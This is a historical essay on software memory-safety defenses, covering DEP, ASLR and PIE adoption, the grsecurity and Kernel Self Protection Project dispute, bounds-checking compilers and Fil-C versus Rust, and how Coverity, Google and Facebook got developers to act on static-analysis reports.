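The original PaX design document of November 2000 expresses the hope that Microsoft would build the feature into a future version of Windows NT, since PaX's author could not change the Windows source code himself. In January 2001, a company called Securewave released a non-executable stack for Windows.

Then three worms spread through Windows machines. Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers through Microsoft's web server in July 2001. Slammer reached about 75,000 machines running Microsoft's database software in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Blaster followed in August 2003 and attacked a service that home computers ran by default. All three worms exploited buffer overflows that Microsoft had already patched, but too few people had installed the patches.

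Windows XP Service Pack 2 came out in August 2004 with a firewall that was on by default and non-executable memory, which Microsoft named Data Execution Prevention (DEP). The worms clearly helped trigger the release, but they don't fully explain DEP. AMD had added a true no-execute permission to its 64-bit processors in 2003, and Intel was adding one too, which removed the performance problem that PaX had to work around. AMD advertised the feature to consumers as "anti virus protection", and when pipacs saw an ad for it on the London Underground in the summer of 2004, he realized that he might have influenced it. The worms and the hardware support arrived so close together that we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

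Even then, DEP by default covered only Windows' own programs and services on most PCs. Other programs had to opt in, because some of them generated code in ordinary data memory and would have crashed under DEP.

Windows Vista added ASLR for consumers in January 2007, again with an exception for existing software. Developers had to set the linker flag /DYNAMICBASE to let Windows move their program or library, and /NXCOMPAT to declare it compatible with DEP. This kept old programs working but left gaps in the protection, because one library at a fixed address is enough to give an attacker code to reuse. According to a post in grsecurity's *Assorted Notes on Defense and Exploitation*, Microsoft's versions of PaX's features still had vulnerabilities years later, some because of deliberate compromises.

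### The main program stays where it is

Linux had a similar gap. Its kernel began randomizing the addresses of the stack and libraries in 2005, but it could randomize the main program's address only if the program was compiled as a position-independent executable (PIE), the relocatable form mentioned earlier.

Position-independent code has to find variables relative to its own location, whereas ordinary code can use their absolute addresses. A 32-bit Intel processor has no direct way to do this, so the compiler sets aside one of its few registers (the processor's fastest storage) to keep track of the location. This slows down code that needs the register for something else. The 64-bit versions have twice as many registers and can address data relative to the current instruction.

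The 10% overhead that Szekeres and colleagues gave for 32-bit machines comes from Payer's *Too much PIE is bad for performance*. He measured it in 2012 on a set of processor-heavy benchmarks, the worst of which slowed down by 26%. In a quick test on 64-bit, he found an average overhead of only 3.61%, or 2.34% as a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, quoted these figures on the oss-sec mailing list in 2014 when it asked Linux vendors whether they would adopt PIE more widely. It suggested that even on 32-bit machines the slowdown might be acceptable for programs that don't keep the processor busy.

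Others had gone ahead by then, as the table shows. Most of its dates come from isopenbsdsecu.re's *Position independent code*. The dates in the last three rows come from Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* and from FreeBSD.

| Year | System | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Hardened Gentoo, Adamantix | All packages built as PIE |
| 2003–2004 | Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux | PIE for critical and network-facing programs |
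| 2011 | iOS 4.3, OS X 10.7 | PIE by default, with warnings for other programs |
| 2012 | Android 4.1 | Support for PIE; version 5.0 later dropped support for anything else |
| 2012 | OpenBSD | Default on most processor families |
| 2014 | Alpine Linux | Default |
| 2015 | Fedora 23 | Default |
| 2016 | Ubuntu 16.10 | Default on 64-bit processors |
| 2017 | Ubuntu 17.10 | Default on all processors |
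| 2021 | FreeBSD | Default for base programs on 64-bit processors |

Apple and Google could require PIE because they controlled the development tools and could use new versions of their systems to restrict what software would run. OpenBSD also preferred to enable PIE by default. In *Converting OpenBSD to PIE*, Stumpf (2015) explained that the project dislikes switches for security features because an attacker may be able to turn them off. Yet OpenBSD left 32-bit PCs until last. Stuart Henderson (2014) wrote in February of that year that it had changed the default there only a couple of months earlier.

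Fedora's developers debated the change in January 2015. Miloslav Trmač, quoted in *F22 System Wide Change* (Jelinek, 2015), was by then convinced that 64-bit programs should be PIE by default. He was torn about 32-bit programs because the overhead might be too high, but perhaps so few people cared about 32-bit machines that consistent defaults would be simpler. Someone had rebuilt GCC's C++ compiler as PIE on a 64-bit machine and found that a long compilation took 2.1% more processor time. Trmač (2015) replied that this was probably the first significant example of a program that the change would affect. Another participant objected that small benchmarks could not show the effect on a whole system, which nobody would know until enough packages had been rebuilt. Dhiru answered that Alpine Linux already built everything as PIE, so whole-system performance could not be that bad.

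Ubuntu at first applied PIE only to selected packages. In 2016, as it prepared to make PIE the default, Beattie (2016) reported in *disable -pie when gcc has it enabled by default* that the change broke the build of the 64-bit Linux kernel, and he had no plans to enable it for 32-bit Intel machines. Other packages failed because they contained hand-written assembly code that worked only at a fixed address or linked to libraries that nobody had rebuilt yet. The Ubuntu Wiki's *SecurityTeam/PIE* page lists these cases with a remedy for each, often just a rebuild or a flag that exempts the package. A year later Ubuntu enabled PIE on 32-bit machines too, and accepted a performance penalty it put at 5–10%.

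64-bit processors removed the main obstacle, but adoption lagged. Fedora changed its default twelve years after AMD's first 64-bit processors came out and three years after Payer published the lower figure. Distributions also had to rebuild thousands of packages and fix the failures. Ubuntu's decision in 2017 suggests that the 10% limit isn't fixed, and that a distribution will accept more overhead on machines that matter less to its users.

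The same argument came up again in 2017, when a developer proposed an option to build the Linux kernel as PIE, which would have widened the range for randomizing its address from 1 to 3 gigabytes. According to the proposal, the overhead would be up to 10% for kernel-heavy work but only 0.5% for a typical job such as compiling. One objection, archived by Xen (2017), a virtualization project, was that 10% overhead would undo 5 to 10 years of painstaking work on the kernel.

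### grsecurity and the mainline kernel

By 2012 PaX had shifted its main focus from protecting programs to protecting the Linux kernel from its own errors. Its USERCOPY feature checks whether data copied between the kernel and a program fits inside the kernel object involved. STACKLEAK erases used parts of the kernel's stack so that later calls cannot disclose what was there. KERNEXEC keeps the kernel from executing code in a program's memory. Intel soon built a similar check into its processors, and the mainline kernel (the version that Linus Torvalds releases) used that check directly.

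Few of the other features reached the mainline kernel. Users who wanted them had to apply grsecurity's patch themselves or choose a distribution such as Hardened Gentoo or Alpine that did it for them. Mainline Linux had ASLR, but with fewer random bits than PaX. In December 2015, when mainline developers were working on a wider range, PaXTeam (2015) remarked in *Increasing the range of address-space layout randomization* that the PaX design had not changed since 2001.

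Kernel developers were reluctant because they expect a contributor to split a large change into small patches that reviewers can understand separately, to justify each one, and to maintain the code afterwards. grsecurity was a single very large patch, and its developers mostly did not submit pieces of it. Torvalds also objects strongly to anything that breaks working programs, and he accused grsecurity's developers of not caring what they broke.

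Spengler and pipacs disagreed. They had written the code largely in their own time, and rewriting it for mainline would have meant years more unpaid work to benefit companies that sold Linux products. They had also designed each defense to cover gaps in the others, so merging them one at a time, perhaps in a weakened form, would lose some of the protection they provided together.

In November 2015 Kees Cook, who had pressed GCC's maintainers about the stronger canary option, started the Kernel Self Protection Project to bring such features into mainline Linux. Its contributors, many of them employed by large companies, took ideas and code from PaX and grsecurity and reworked them into patches kernel maintainers would accept. A version of USERCOPY entered Linux 4.8 in 2016, and STACKLEAK followed in Linux 4.20 at the end of 2018.

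The process changed the features. In November 2017 Torvalds refused an extension of the USERCOPY checks because it would stop an operation as soon as it found a violation. He wanted new checks to print a warning first, so that users could report harmless cases before anything broke. The extension went into Linux 4.16 with such a fallback. To a security researcher, a defense that only warns lets the attack through, but Torvalds considered a false positive on millions of machines the larger danger, as did the vendors that Szekeres and colleagues had described.

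Meanwhile, grsecurity withdrew its patches from public release in two stages. In 2015 it restricted its stable patches to paying sponsors, complaining that a company in the embedded-device industry was misusing its name and violating its license. In April 2017 it stopped publishing the remaining test patches. Its developers argued that others were profiting from their work and that the Kernel Self Protection Project introduced errors by copying code without fully understanding it. Supporters of the mainline effort answered that a protection available only to subscribers does not protect the billions of other devices that run Linux. Gentoo removed its hardened kernel that summer because the patches were no longer public. The dispute continued into 2020, when grsecurity presented a "report card" at a Linux security conference on ten years of mainline security, including the Kernel Self Protection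 Project.

Both sides have a point. pipacs and Spengler demonstrated these defenses years before anyone else shipped them, but had little incentive to do the tedious work of integration. The project that did this work shipped weaker versions later, but got them onto far more machines.

### Where the defaults are still missing

A new default in Ubuntu or Fedora reaches everyone who installs the next release, but not routers or cameras whose manufacturers compile their own versions of Linux and then rarely update them.

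Some of these devices were hard to protect from the start. Many routers used MIPS processors, most of which had a single TLB for instructions and data. PaX's method relies on a separate TLB for each, and in 2003 its developers called MIPS "hopeless in general". In 2009 pipacs still listed MIPS network equipment and ARM phones among the machines that most needed protection. Phones got that protection when Apple and Google changed their defaults.

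Most other embedded devices did not adopt these defenses. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, published in 2022, Ruotong Yu and colleagues checked the programs and kernels in more than 10,000 firmware images for Linux-based devices for the standard mitigations against memory corruption. They found adoption rates several times lower than on desktop systems, and newer firmware was no better protected than older firmware. Hardware support and compiler options had by then been available for well over a decade, so overhead can hardly be the main explanation. The manufacturer has to turn the protections on, and the device's owner can't easily check whether it did.

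## Safe C dialects and bounds-checking compilers, 1997–2026

Bounds checking catches a memory error when a pointer leaves its object or when the program tries to use that pointer. Geoff Keating considered it a more general solution than ProPolice. Yet *Not Quite Write* (Jacobs and Volckaert, 2024) still put the overhead of complete checking well beyond what typical production systems can tolerate. Partial checking was more widely adopted, mostly in testing.

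Bounds are easy to check in a language like Pascal, where every array access names the array. A C pointer is just an address. The program can do arithmetic on it, store it and pass it to functions where the array's declaration is not in scope. A checker therefore has to work out which object the pointer is supposed to refer to. It can keep that information with the pointer or with the object.

### Bounds attached to the pointer

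A "fat pointer" holds three addresses, the pointer itself and the lower and upper limits of its object. The program checks the pointer against these limits before each access. CCured, a system for existing C programs from the University of California, Berkeley, reduced the number of checks by sorting a program's pointers according to how the program uses them (Necula, McPeak and Weimer, *CCured*, 2002). This analysis could prove that most or all pointers in many programs were safe, so only the rest needed checks at run time.

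Fat pointers don't work properly with libraries that nobody has recompiled. Suppose a record on a 32-bit machine holds a pointer followed by a number. In ordinary C, the pointer takes up bytes 1 to 4 and the number bytes 5 to 8. A 12-byte fat pointer moves the number to bytes 13 to 16. An old library still reads bytes 5 to 8, so it gets part of the pointer instead of the number.

CCured's first version often ran into this problem because it needed high-overhead pointers wherever its analysis could not verify a conversion between pointer types. *CCured in the Real World* (Condit, Harren and colleagues, 2003) extended the analysis to verify many more of these conversions in advance.

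Cyclone, a safe dialect of C, also used fat pointers and required programmers to mark in the source code what kind of pointer they wanted. Szekeres and colleagues dismissed both CCured and Cyclone as impractical for large code bases because they needed such annotations. That is a little unfair to CCured, which infers most of the information. But annotations understandably put people off, because old code often doesn't state how long an array is, and someone has to read the function and its callers to find out. A program written in a dialect also depends on somebody maintaining the dialect's compiler.

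*SoftBound* (Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues, 2009), from the University of Pennsylvania, required no annotations and kept pointers at their normal size by storing their bounds in a separate table. The program looks up a pointer's bounds using the address where the pointer is stored, and whenever it copies a pointer, it copies the table entry too. *SoftBound* includes a formal proof that this catches every spatial error, even in programs that convert pointers arbitrarily.

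The proof covers only code compiled with SoftBound. If an unmodified library changes a pointer that it shares with the program, it does not update the table, so the next check uses the old bounds and may stop a correct program. SoftBound also does not detect uses after free. An extension called CETS gives every object a unique number, which becomes invalid when the program frees the object, and associates each pointer with its object's number. According to the survey by Szekeres and colleagues, the two together provide full memory safety with an average overhead of 116%.

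### Bounds attached to the object

*Backwards-compatible bounds checking for arrays and pointers in C programs* (Jones and Kelly, 1997) leaves pointers unchanged, so unmodified libraries still work, and keeps a table of all objects in memory. When a program does arithmetic on a pointer, the checker looks up the object that contains the old address and verifies that the new address is in the same object.

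This runs into difficulty with an ordinary loop that sets 100 integers to zero:

```c
int *a = malloc(100 * sizeof(int));
for (int *p = a; p < &a[100]; ++p)
    *p = 0;
```

If the array holds 100 four-byte integers and starts at address 1000, it ends at 1399. After the last integer, `++p` moves the pointer to 1400, and the loop stops without using it. The C standard allows a pointer one element past the end of an array, but another object may start at 1400. Because the checker identifies objects only by their addresses, it would treat `p` as having crossed into that object and raise a false alarm. A checker with fat pointers avoids this problem because `p` would still carry the bounds 1000 and 1399, and the program never reads or writes through it at 1400.

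Jones and Kelly solved this by leaving at least one unused byte after each object. They could not pad function parameters, because unmodified code reads parameters from fixed places, so a few errors there go undetected.

Many programs also create harmless pointers that the C standard doesn't allow. Ghostscript, a program that displays PostScript files, started its stack pointers one element before the beginning of each stack, and Jones and Kelly had to change that code. The scripting language Tcl/Tk needed 11 changes in about 120,000 lines. In *A Practical Dynamic Buffer Overflow Detector*, Ruwase and Lam presented a later checker called CRED, which tracks these stray pointers in a second data structure, so the source code doesn't have to change. They wrote that earlier detectors had not been widely adopted because those tools missed some attacks, broke existing code or added too much overhead.

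Object bounds also miss errors inside an object. If a record contains two arrays of ten integers each, a loop can write twenty integers into the first array and overwrite the second without triggering an alarm. The checker can't forbid this, because C programs often treat a whole record as one block of memory, for example to clear it.

### Powers of two

Most of the overhead of Jones and Kelly's method comes from searching the table. *Baggy Bounds Checking* (Akritidis, Costa and colleagues, 2009) replaced the search with a simple calculation. The system rounds the size of every object up to a power of two and places the object at a multiple of that size. For example, a 100-byte object gets 128 (2⁷) bytes. All addresses in this block then differ only in their last 7 bits.

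The table only has to store the exponent e, which is 7 here and fits in one byte. If p is the old address and p′ the new one, the new address is in the block exactly when

(p ⊕ p′) >> e = 0,

where ⊕ is the same exclusive or as in the XOR canary and >> e means dropping the last e bits. The result is zero only if the two addresses differ nowhere except in their last 7 bits.

An overflow into bytes 101 to 128 goes undetected, but it reaches only padding. The system clears the padding when it allocates the object, so an attacker cannot read what an earlier object left there. If a pointer is just outside an object, the system sets the highest bit of its address, which makes the processor stop the program if the program tries to use that pointer.

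The figures below come from each system's own paper, except for CRED's, which is from the 2013 survey.

| System | Bounds attached to | Cost in running time | Unmodified libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Kelly, 1997 | Object | Most programs 5 to 6 times slower | Work |
| CCured, 2002 | Pointer | 0–150% overhead | Often failed with the first version |
| CRED | Object | About twice the running time, checking only character arrays | Work |
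| SoftBound, 2009 | Pointer, in a separate table | 67% overhead on average | Work within limits |
| Baggy Bounds, 2009 | Object | 60% overhead on average, 127% at worst | Work |

The survey gives the slowdown from Jones and Kelly's checker as 11 to 12 times, about twice their own figure. The test programs probably explain the gap, since the slowdown depends on how heavily a program uses pointers. When Akritidis and colleagues put Jones and Kelly's kind of table into their own system, a set of processor-heavy benchmarks took ten times as long on average. Jones and Kelly advised against using their checker in production. They thought a performance loss of 10–15% would be acceptable there, but doubted they could ever get it that low.

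Baggy Bounds did have overhead that low for some programs. It reduced the throughput of the Apache web server by 8% with the processor fully loaded, and slowed the tests of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by 10%. It also stopped 17 of 18 attacks in a standard collection, missing only an overflow inside a record. By the survey's criteria, a server operator could have considered it in 2009. But it was a prototype for 32-bit Windows, built on a Microsoft framework for experimental compilers, and it did not yet support C++. Most people who ran Apache on Linux used GCC, and nobody had added Baggy Bounds to GCC, a step that canaries had also needed.

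### Checking only writes

Programs read memory much more often than they write to it, so leaving reads unchecked saves a lot of time. Checking only writes cut SoftBound's overhead from 67% to 21%, and it still detected every vulnerability in the test collection that Nagarakatte and colleagues used. Later researchers often assumed that leaving reads unchecked gave up only protection against information leaks.

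Jacobs and Volckaert showed that leaving reads unchecked also lets an attacker redirect writes. Suppose a program loads the pointer at position i in an array and writes through it. An attacker who controls i can make the program read past the end of the array and load a different pointer, perhaps one to the variable that records who is an administrator. The write then passes its check because the pointer is genuine and the write stays within the bounds of the object it points to.

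They carried out this attack on a program protected by SoftBound. They also searched the 1,000 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and found that the code patterns the attack needs were common. The search couldn't show how many of these an attacker could exploit. Still, the protection that comes with the 21% figure is considerably weaker than the test collection suggested, because the collection contained no attacks designed against the shortcut.

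### Checked C

Microsoft Research introduced Checked C in 2015 and tried to make annotations less burdensome. Checked C adds three pointer types to C, for single objects, arrays, and strings that end in a zero byte. The programmer declares how many elements an array pointer covers, often by naming another variable that holds the length. The compiler inserts run-time checks for memory accesses it cannot prove safe.

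Pointers keep their normal size and ordinary C remains valid, so a team can convert one file or function at a time. Programmers can also describe the bounds that an old library function expects without changing the library. These features address the main complaints about Cyclone and CCured, but programmers must still prevent use-after-free errors themselves.

By 2026 Checked C had not become part of a mainstream compiler. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept whose modified versions of Clang are obsolete. The version tested in the paper was based on Clang 12. A companion tool added the annotations automatically to 33 small benchmark programs, and 14 of the results did not compile. All 14 used OpenMP, a common way to spread work over several processors. Checked C's designers had solved the compatibility problem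 in principle, but it still depended on a separate compiler that fell behind, as StackGuard had in the 1990s.

### Where bounds checks caught on

AddressSanitizer, a checker built into GCC and Clang, succeeded as a testing tool. It is a sanitizer, a tool that has the compiler insert checks to expose hidden errors during testing. AddressSanitizer surrounds objects with forbidden zones, marks freed memory as forbidden, and checks every access against a map of allowed memory. Developers only have to switch on a compiler option.

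In a 2013 survey, Szekeres and colleagues reported that AddressSanitizer slows programs by 73%, while Memcheck, an older tool that needs no recompilation, makes them about ten times slower. They considered these two perhaps the most widely used tools for finding memory errors. Neither catches every error, because an old pointer to freed memory looks valid again once the program has reused that memory.

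AddressSanitizer has higher overhead than SoftBound or Baggy Bounds and gives weaker guarantees than SoftBound. People use it because it is meant for testing, where a developer can wait twice as long for a test to finish and wants errors to cause crashes. It does not have to protect customers' machines, and its developers warn against using it for that. It finds only the errors that a test happens to trigger.

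In production, bounds checks were more successful where the program already stored the bounds. The C++ standard library provides arrays and strings that store their own length, and a hardened version of the library compares each index with that length before it fetches an element. Google and others run such libraries in production. Pointers keep their usual format, and programmers add no annotations. The checks don't cover ordinary C pointers or most uses after free, so they guarantee much less than SoftBound does.

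Apple's bounds-safety extension for C combines the older approaches. Programmers annotate the pointers that functions and records share with other code, as in Checked C. The compiler automatically uses fat pointers for local variables. Libraries don't access those variables, so their larger size can't break compatibility with them. This limits annotations and layout changes to the places where each does the least harm, but programmers still have to edit the source.

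### Fil-C and the argument with Rust

Fil-C is a compiler for C and C++ that goes back to complete checking. It tracks which memory each pointer may access and stops the program at any invalid access, including a use after free. To handle use after free, it relies on a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only when no pointer to it remains. Sarnacki (2026), in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, lists as drawbacks that programs compiled with Fil-C don't work with libraries built by other compilers, that they need the garbage collector, and that they may be "a few times slower in some cases". The slowdown is his rough estimate rather than a measurement. CCured had the same library problem in 2002, and Fil-C's users solve it by recompiling everything.

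Some advocates of Fil-C, including its creator, argue that it is safer than Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects most memory errors before a program runs. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, and a mistake there can still corrupt memory. Fil-C has no such exception for the C code it compiles. On this view, anyone who cares about memory safety should recompile existing C programs with Fil-C rather than promote a new language. Zig's creator took a similar position when he proposed a compilation mode inspired by Fil-C for Zig, another low-level language.

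Sarnacki, who reports these arguments to criticize them, accepts that many everyday programs could run several times slower without anyone noticing, and he hopes their developers will offer Fil-C versions. But other programs can't use a garbage collector or have to work with existing libraries, and Rust is often a good fit for them. He also cites Google's figures for Android, where about 5 million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release.

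He also points out that Fil-C turns a memory error into a crash, which is much better than letting an attacker take over the machine, but someone still has to fix the bug. An attacker who can crash a server at will can also do damage, as with the Apache restarts under ASLR.

Fil-C's guarantee is stronger, as its advocates say, as long as Fil-C itself works correctly. But it only helps programs whose developers accept the overhead, and SoftBound's history suggests that few will do so for a strong guarantee alone. Fil-C probably has the best chance with programs that spend most of their time waiting rather than computing and whose source code, including libraries, is freely available.

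Laramore and colleagues compared Rust with combinations of older defenses for C, though not with Fil-C or Apple's extension. They combined Checked C with one of two replacement memory allocators: FFMalloc, which never reuses an address, or MarkUs, which reuses a freed object's memory only after finding no remaining pointers to the object. If these tools work as their designers claim, such a combination covers five of six classes of memory error. The sixth class, the use of uninitialized variables, accounted for only 19 of the 12,306 published vulnerabilities in the six classes, so the combination would come close to Rust.

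Rust had the lowest median running time in seven of nine small tasks. Where the C programs with added protection were slower than Rust, they were 1.5 to 4.5 times slower. Checked C also crashed immediately when combined with a hardware-assisted version of AddressSanitizer.

The speed comparison is weak evidence about large programs. The team ran short programs from a programming contest on one laptop, under a version of Linux that volunteers had developed without the manufacturer's documentation. The results also conflict in places. For example, the allocators can slow programs such as k-nucleotide by more than 70% according to the text, but k-nucleotide was measured running 3.7% faster with FFMalloc on its own. The failures to compile are more informative, because a developer who wanted to protect an existing C program with Checked C would face them before speed mattered.

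## Static analysis, 2000–2026

A static analyzer checks a program's code for errors without running it. Because it leaves the program unchanged, it avoids the slowdown and the incompatibility with existing libraries that counted against bounds checkers. But developers have to read the analyzer's reports and decide which ones are right, and for years most developers didn't do this work.

### Missed errors and false alarms

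Programs that do several things at once use locks to keep two threads from changing the same data simultaneously. A thread that takes a lock has to release it, or the others may wait forever. An analyzer can check this rule by following every path through the code and reporting any that takes a lock without releasing it. For example:

```c
if (shared) lock(&m);
update(record);
if (shared) unlock(&m);
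```

Two tests with two outcomes each give four paths. On one of them, the program takes the lock and never releases it. An analyzer that treats the tests as independent will report that path. If `shared` doesn't change between the tests, the program can't follow the path and the report is a false alarm. But if `update` changes `shared`, the error may be real. To determine whether it does, the analyzer has to examine `update` and every function it calls. Each further test doubles the number of paths, so ten tests in a row give 1,024.

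No analyzer can answer such questions correctly for every program, which follows from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Designers therefore have to choose how an analyzer handles doubtful cases. Reporting them all gives developers false alarms, while omitting them leaves some real errors unreported. Researchers call an analyzer "sound" if it never misses an error of the kind it checks for.

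### What 1,000 reports mean for a team

The "false-positive rate" of a static analyzer usually means the share of its reports that are wrong. At a rate of 30%, a team that receives 1,000 reports has 700 real errors and 300 false alarms. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, the team spends 250 hours, including 75 on false alarms, which seems reasonable for finding 700 errors.

Developers form their opinion of a tool long before they have read a thousand reports. If 30% of reports are false alarms and they come in random order, the chance of at least one among the first three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. At a rate of 10%, it is about 27%. In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster, because an analyzer that models one function incorrectly can repeat the error wherever the program calls that function.

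Developers also misjudge reports. If 300 of a tool's 1,000 reports are false alarms, and developers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the 700 real errors, they will think that 440 of the reports, or 44%, are false.

### Coverity

Dawson Engler's group at Stanford began working in 1999 on ways to find as many serious bugs as possible in large systems, according to *A couple billion lines of code later* (Chou, Chelf and colleagues). In 2002 the company Coverity turned the group's analyzer into a product. Coverity had about 700 customers by December 2009, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010).

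The analyzer was deliberately unsound. It skipped code that caused too many false alarms or was too hard to analyze, sometimes whole files. This was controversial among researchers around 2000, but it let the analyzer check millions of lines of code with little manual setup.

Coverity found customers' code harder to get hold of than it expected. Customers refused to let anyone change their build systems, so the first version of Coverity's tool replayed the commands printed by a build. At one company, the tool misread a directory name, and a cleanup command then deleted every file on the machine. Customers' compilers also accepted code that the C standard forbids, and customers blamed Coverity when its tool rejected that code. Coverity bought obsolete compilers on eBay to find out what they accepted.

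Coverity found that a false-positive rate above 30% could easily lead people to ignore the tool and to label complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. It aimed for a rate below 20% in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually prioritized reducing false alarms over finding more bugs.

Developers also rejected correct reports that they didn't understand, so better analysis could not fully solve the problem. When the tool found writes just past the end of an array, one programmer insisted that the C standard allowed them. The standard allows a pointer to that position, but not a write to it. Coverity dropped some analyses because their reports were too hard to explain. For years it didn't check for concurrency errors, which arise when threads interfere with each other, even though it could have found them fairly easily.

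Other customers understood the error reports but didn't care. When they were told that an error would corrupt memory, they replied that the program would crash and somebody would call them.

Improving the tool could also upset customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that version 2.4 found. It then installed version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone his team's work, and that Coverity had missed so many errors the first time. Some companies never upgraded, which guaranteed that their error counts would go down. Coverity tried to keep changes in the reported errors below 5% per release, and so gave up many techniques that would have found more errors.

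The 30% threshold is a vendor's rule of thumb, and Bessey and colleagues themselves warn against drawing lessons from a single company. But they did watch the tool fail in front of many different customers.

### What developers said

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought such tools were useful. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 had trouble adjusting the tools to their needs, 15 said the tools fitted badly into their work, and 14 disliked how the tools presented their output.

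Several of the developers interviewed wanted to hide a warning temporarily. With existing tools, they often had to either see the warning every time or turn off its whole category, and one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn the category back on. Most wanted the tool to suggest a fix. Everyone interviewed had already used an analyzer, so the study provides little evidence about developers who had never tried one.

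### Three failures at Google

FindBugs, developed by William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, looks for suspicious patterns in Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to introduce it at Google. Because Java already checks array bounds and manages memory, these attempts are evidence about developers' habits rather than about memory corruption.

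In 2006 Google ran FindBugs every night over its whole codebase and listed the results on a web page. Few people looked at the page, because it wasn't part of their normal work and it mixed new problems with old ones.

Next, a small team sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to act on.

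In its third attempt, Google put the warnings into code review, where another engineer reads each change before it enters the codebase. Later tools succeeded in code review, but FindBugs failed there too. Results often arrived late or out of date, and too many did not interest developers. Each developer could also filter the warnings differently, so a type of problem that one person cleaned up soon came back if a colleague had hidden the warning. Google dropped the integration in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. In 2014 only 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

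### Tricorder and the "effective false positive"

Google's next system, Tricorder, shows results from many analyzers during code review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an **effective false positive** as any report that a developer chooses not to act on. A correct report therefore counts as a false positive if the developer ignores it because they don't understand it. An incorrect report doesn't count if the developer makes the suggested change anyway, perhaps because it makes the code easier to read.

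Under each report are buttons with which a reviewer can ask for a fix or call the report not useful, and the author can apply a suggested fix. Google calculates a rate for every analyzer:

not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks / ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks)

When an analyzer's "not useful" rate reaches 10%, it goes on probation and its developers have to improve it. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch it off immediately. By January 2018, Tricorder was receiving about 250 "not useful" clicks a day, compared with more than 5,000 requests for a fix and about 3,000 applied fixes, for an overall "not useful" rate of about 3%.

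By definition, a report that a developer ignores without clicking is an effective false positive, but the formula leaves it out, so this figure is too low. The 10% limit therefore isn't directly comparable with Coverity's 20% or 30%, which refer to reports that are actually wrong or that customers consider wrong.

Still, the clicks let Google quickly find out what annoyed people. About once a week, someone complained that a check on a text-formatting function was wrong. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers were using others. The complaints stopped once Google explained this directly in the message. Coverity had faced the same kind of misunderstanding, but it could rarely see its customers' code, and it removed many checks that were hard to explain.

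Google also stopped letting individual developers choose their own settings. A project can enable additional checks, but everyone working on it sees the same results. Many of Johnson's interviewees wanted personal settings, but Google's experience with FindBugs suggests that such settings can make a tool less useful to a team.

The most reliable checks went into the compiler, where an error stops the build. Google allows no effective false positives for these checks. Before Google enables one, the responsible team finds every existing violation in the codebase and sends the code's owners a fix. Developers then see errors only in code they have just written.

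### Infer at Facebook

Most of Google's analyzers were simple and looked for local patterns. Facebook's Infer analyzes programs much more deeply. It summarizes what each function requires and may return, and uses that summary wherever the program calls the function. This lets it find errors that span several functions without reanalyzing the whole program after each change. In OpenSSL, for example, it traced a missing value through a chain of calls to where the program would have crashed.

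Infer came out of academic research and a startup called Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013. At first Facebook ran it once a night on its Android code. The Infer team selected 20 to 30 reports and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it. Developers acted on almost none of the assigned reports, although the team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false.

Facebook then ran Infer on each change as a developer submitted it for review, and posted the results as comments. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the fix rate rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were the same. Facebook gave a rate of around 80% in its post about Infer.

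Facebook's developers were less surprised than the Infer team. A report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to remember how that code works. It may also reach the wrong person, since the code's author might have left the company. During a review, the author is already thinking about the change and expects to revise it.

Timing probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The nightly trial involved very few reports and covered code already in use, where people had presumably noticed the worst errors, whereas comments during review normally concern only new problems. Google found a similar pattern when it surveyed its developers. They considered 74% of the problems reported by the compiler real, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the lower figure to testing and review having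 already caught the more serious errors.

Reports that arrive at the right time also have to be worth reading, as the third FindBugs attempt showed. But developers will put up with more trouble for an important error. Facebook's engineers asked for help with concurrency errors while converting part of the Android app to use multiple threads. They fixed only about half of the reports from Infer's concurrency checker, but they valued it because such errors are hard to track down by hand. Coverity had struggled to sell the same kind of check to people who had not asked for it.

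Facebook handled noisy security checks by sending their results to different people depending on how reliable each check was. Its other analyzer, Zoncolan, follows untrusted data through the company's web code. If a check is very reliable, Zoncolan comments on the developer's change. Less certain reports go to a security engineer on duty, and the rest go to specialists who search the whole codebase. Over six months, this prevented 211 severe problems during code review and found 122 more in existing code. Specialists also lose time to false alarms, but finding vulnerabilities is their job.

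### Language models as filters

A language model can read an analyzer's report together with the surrounding code and judge whether the error is real. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, considers combining language models with analyzers promising, especially for deciding whether an attacker could reach a reported flaw. It finds limited evidence for letting AI agents do security work on their own.

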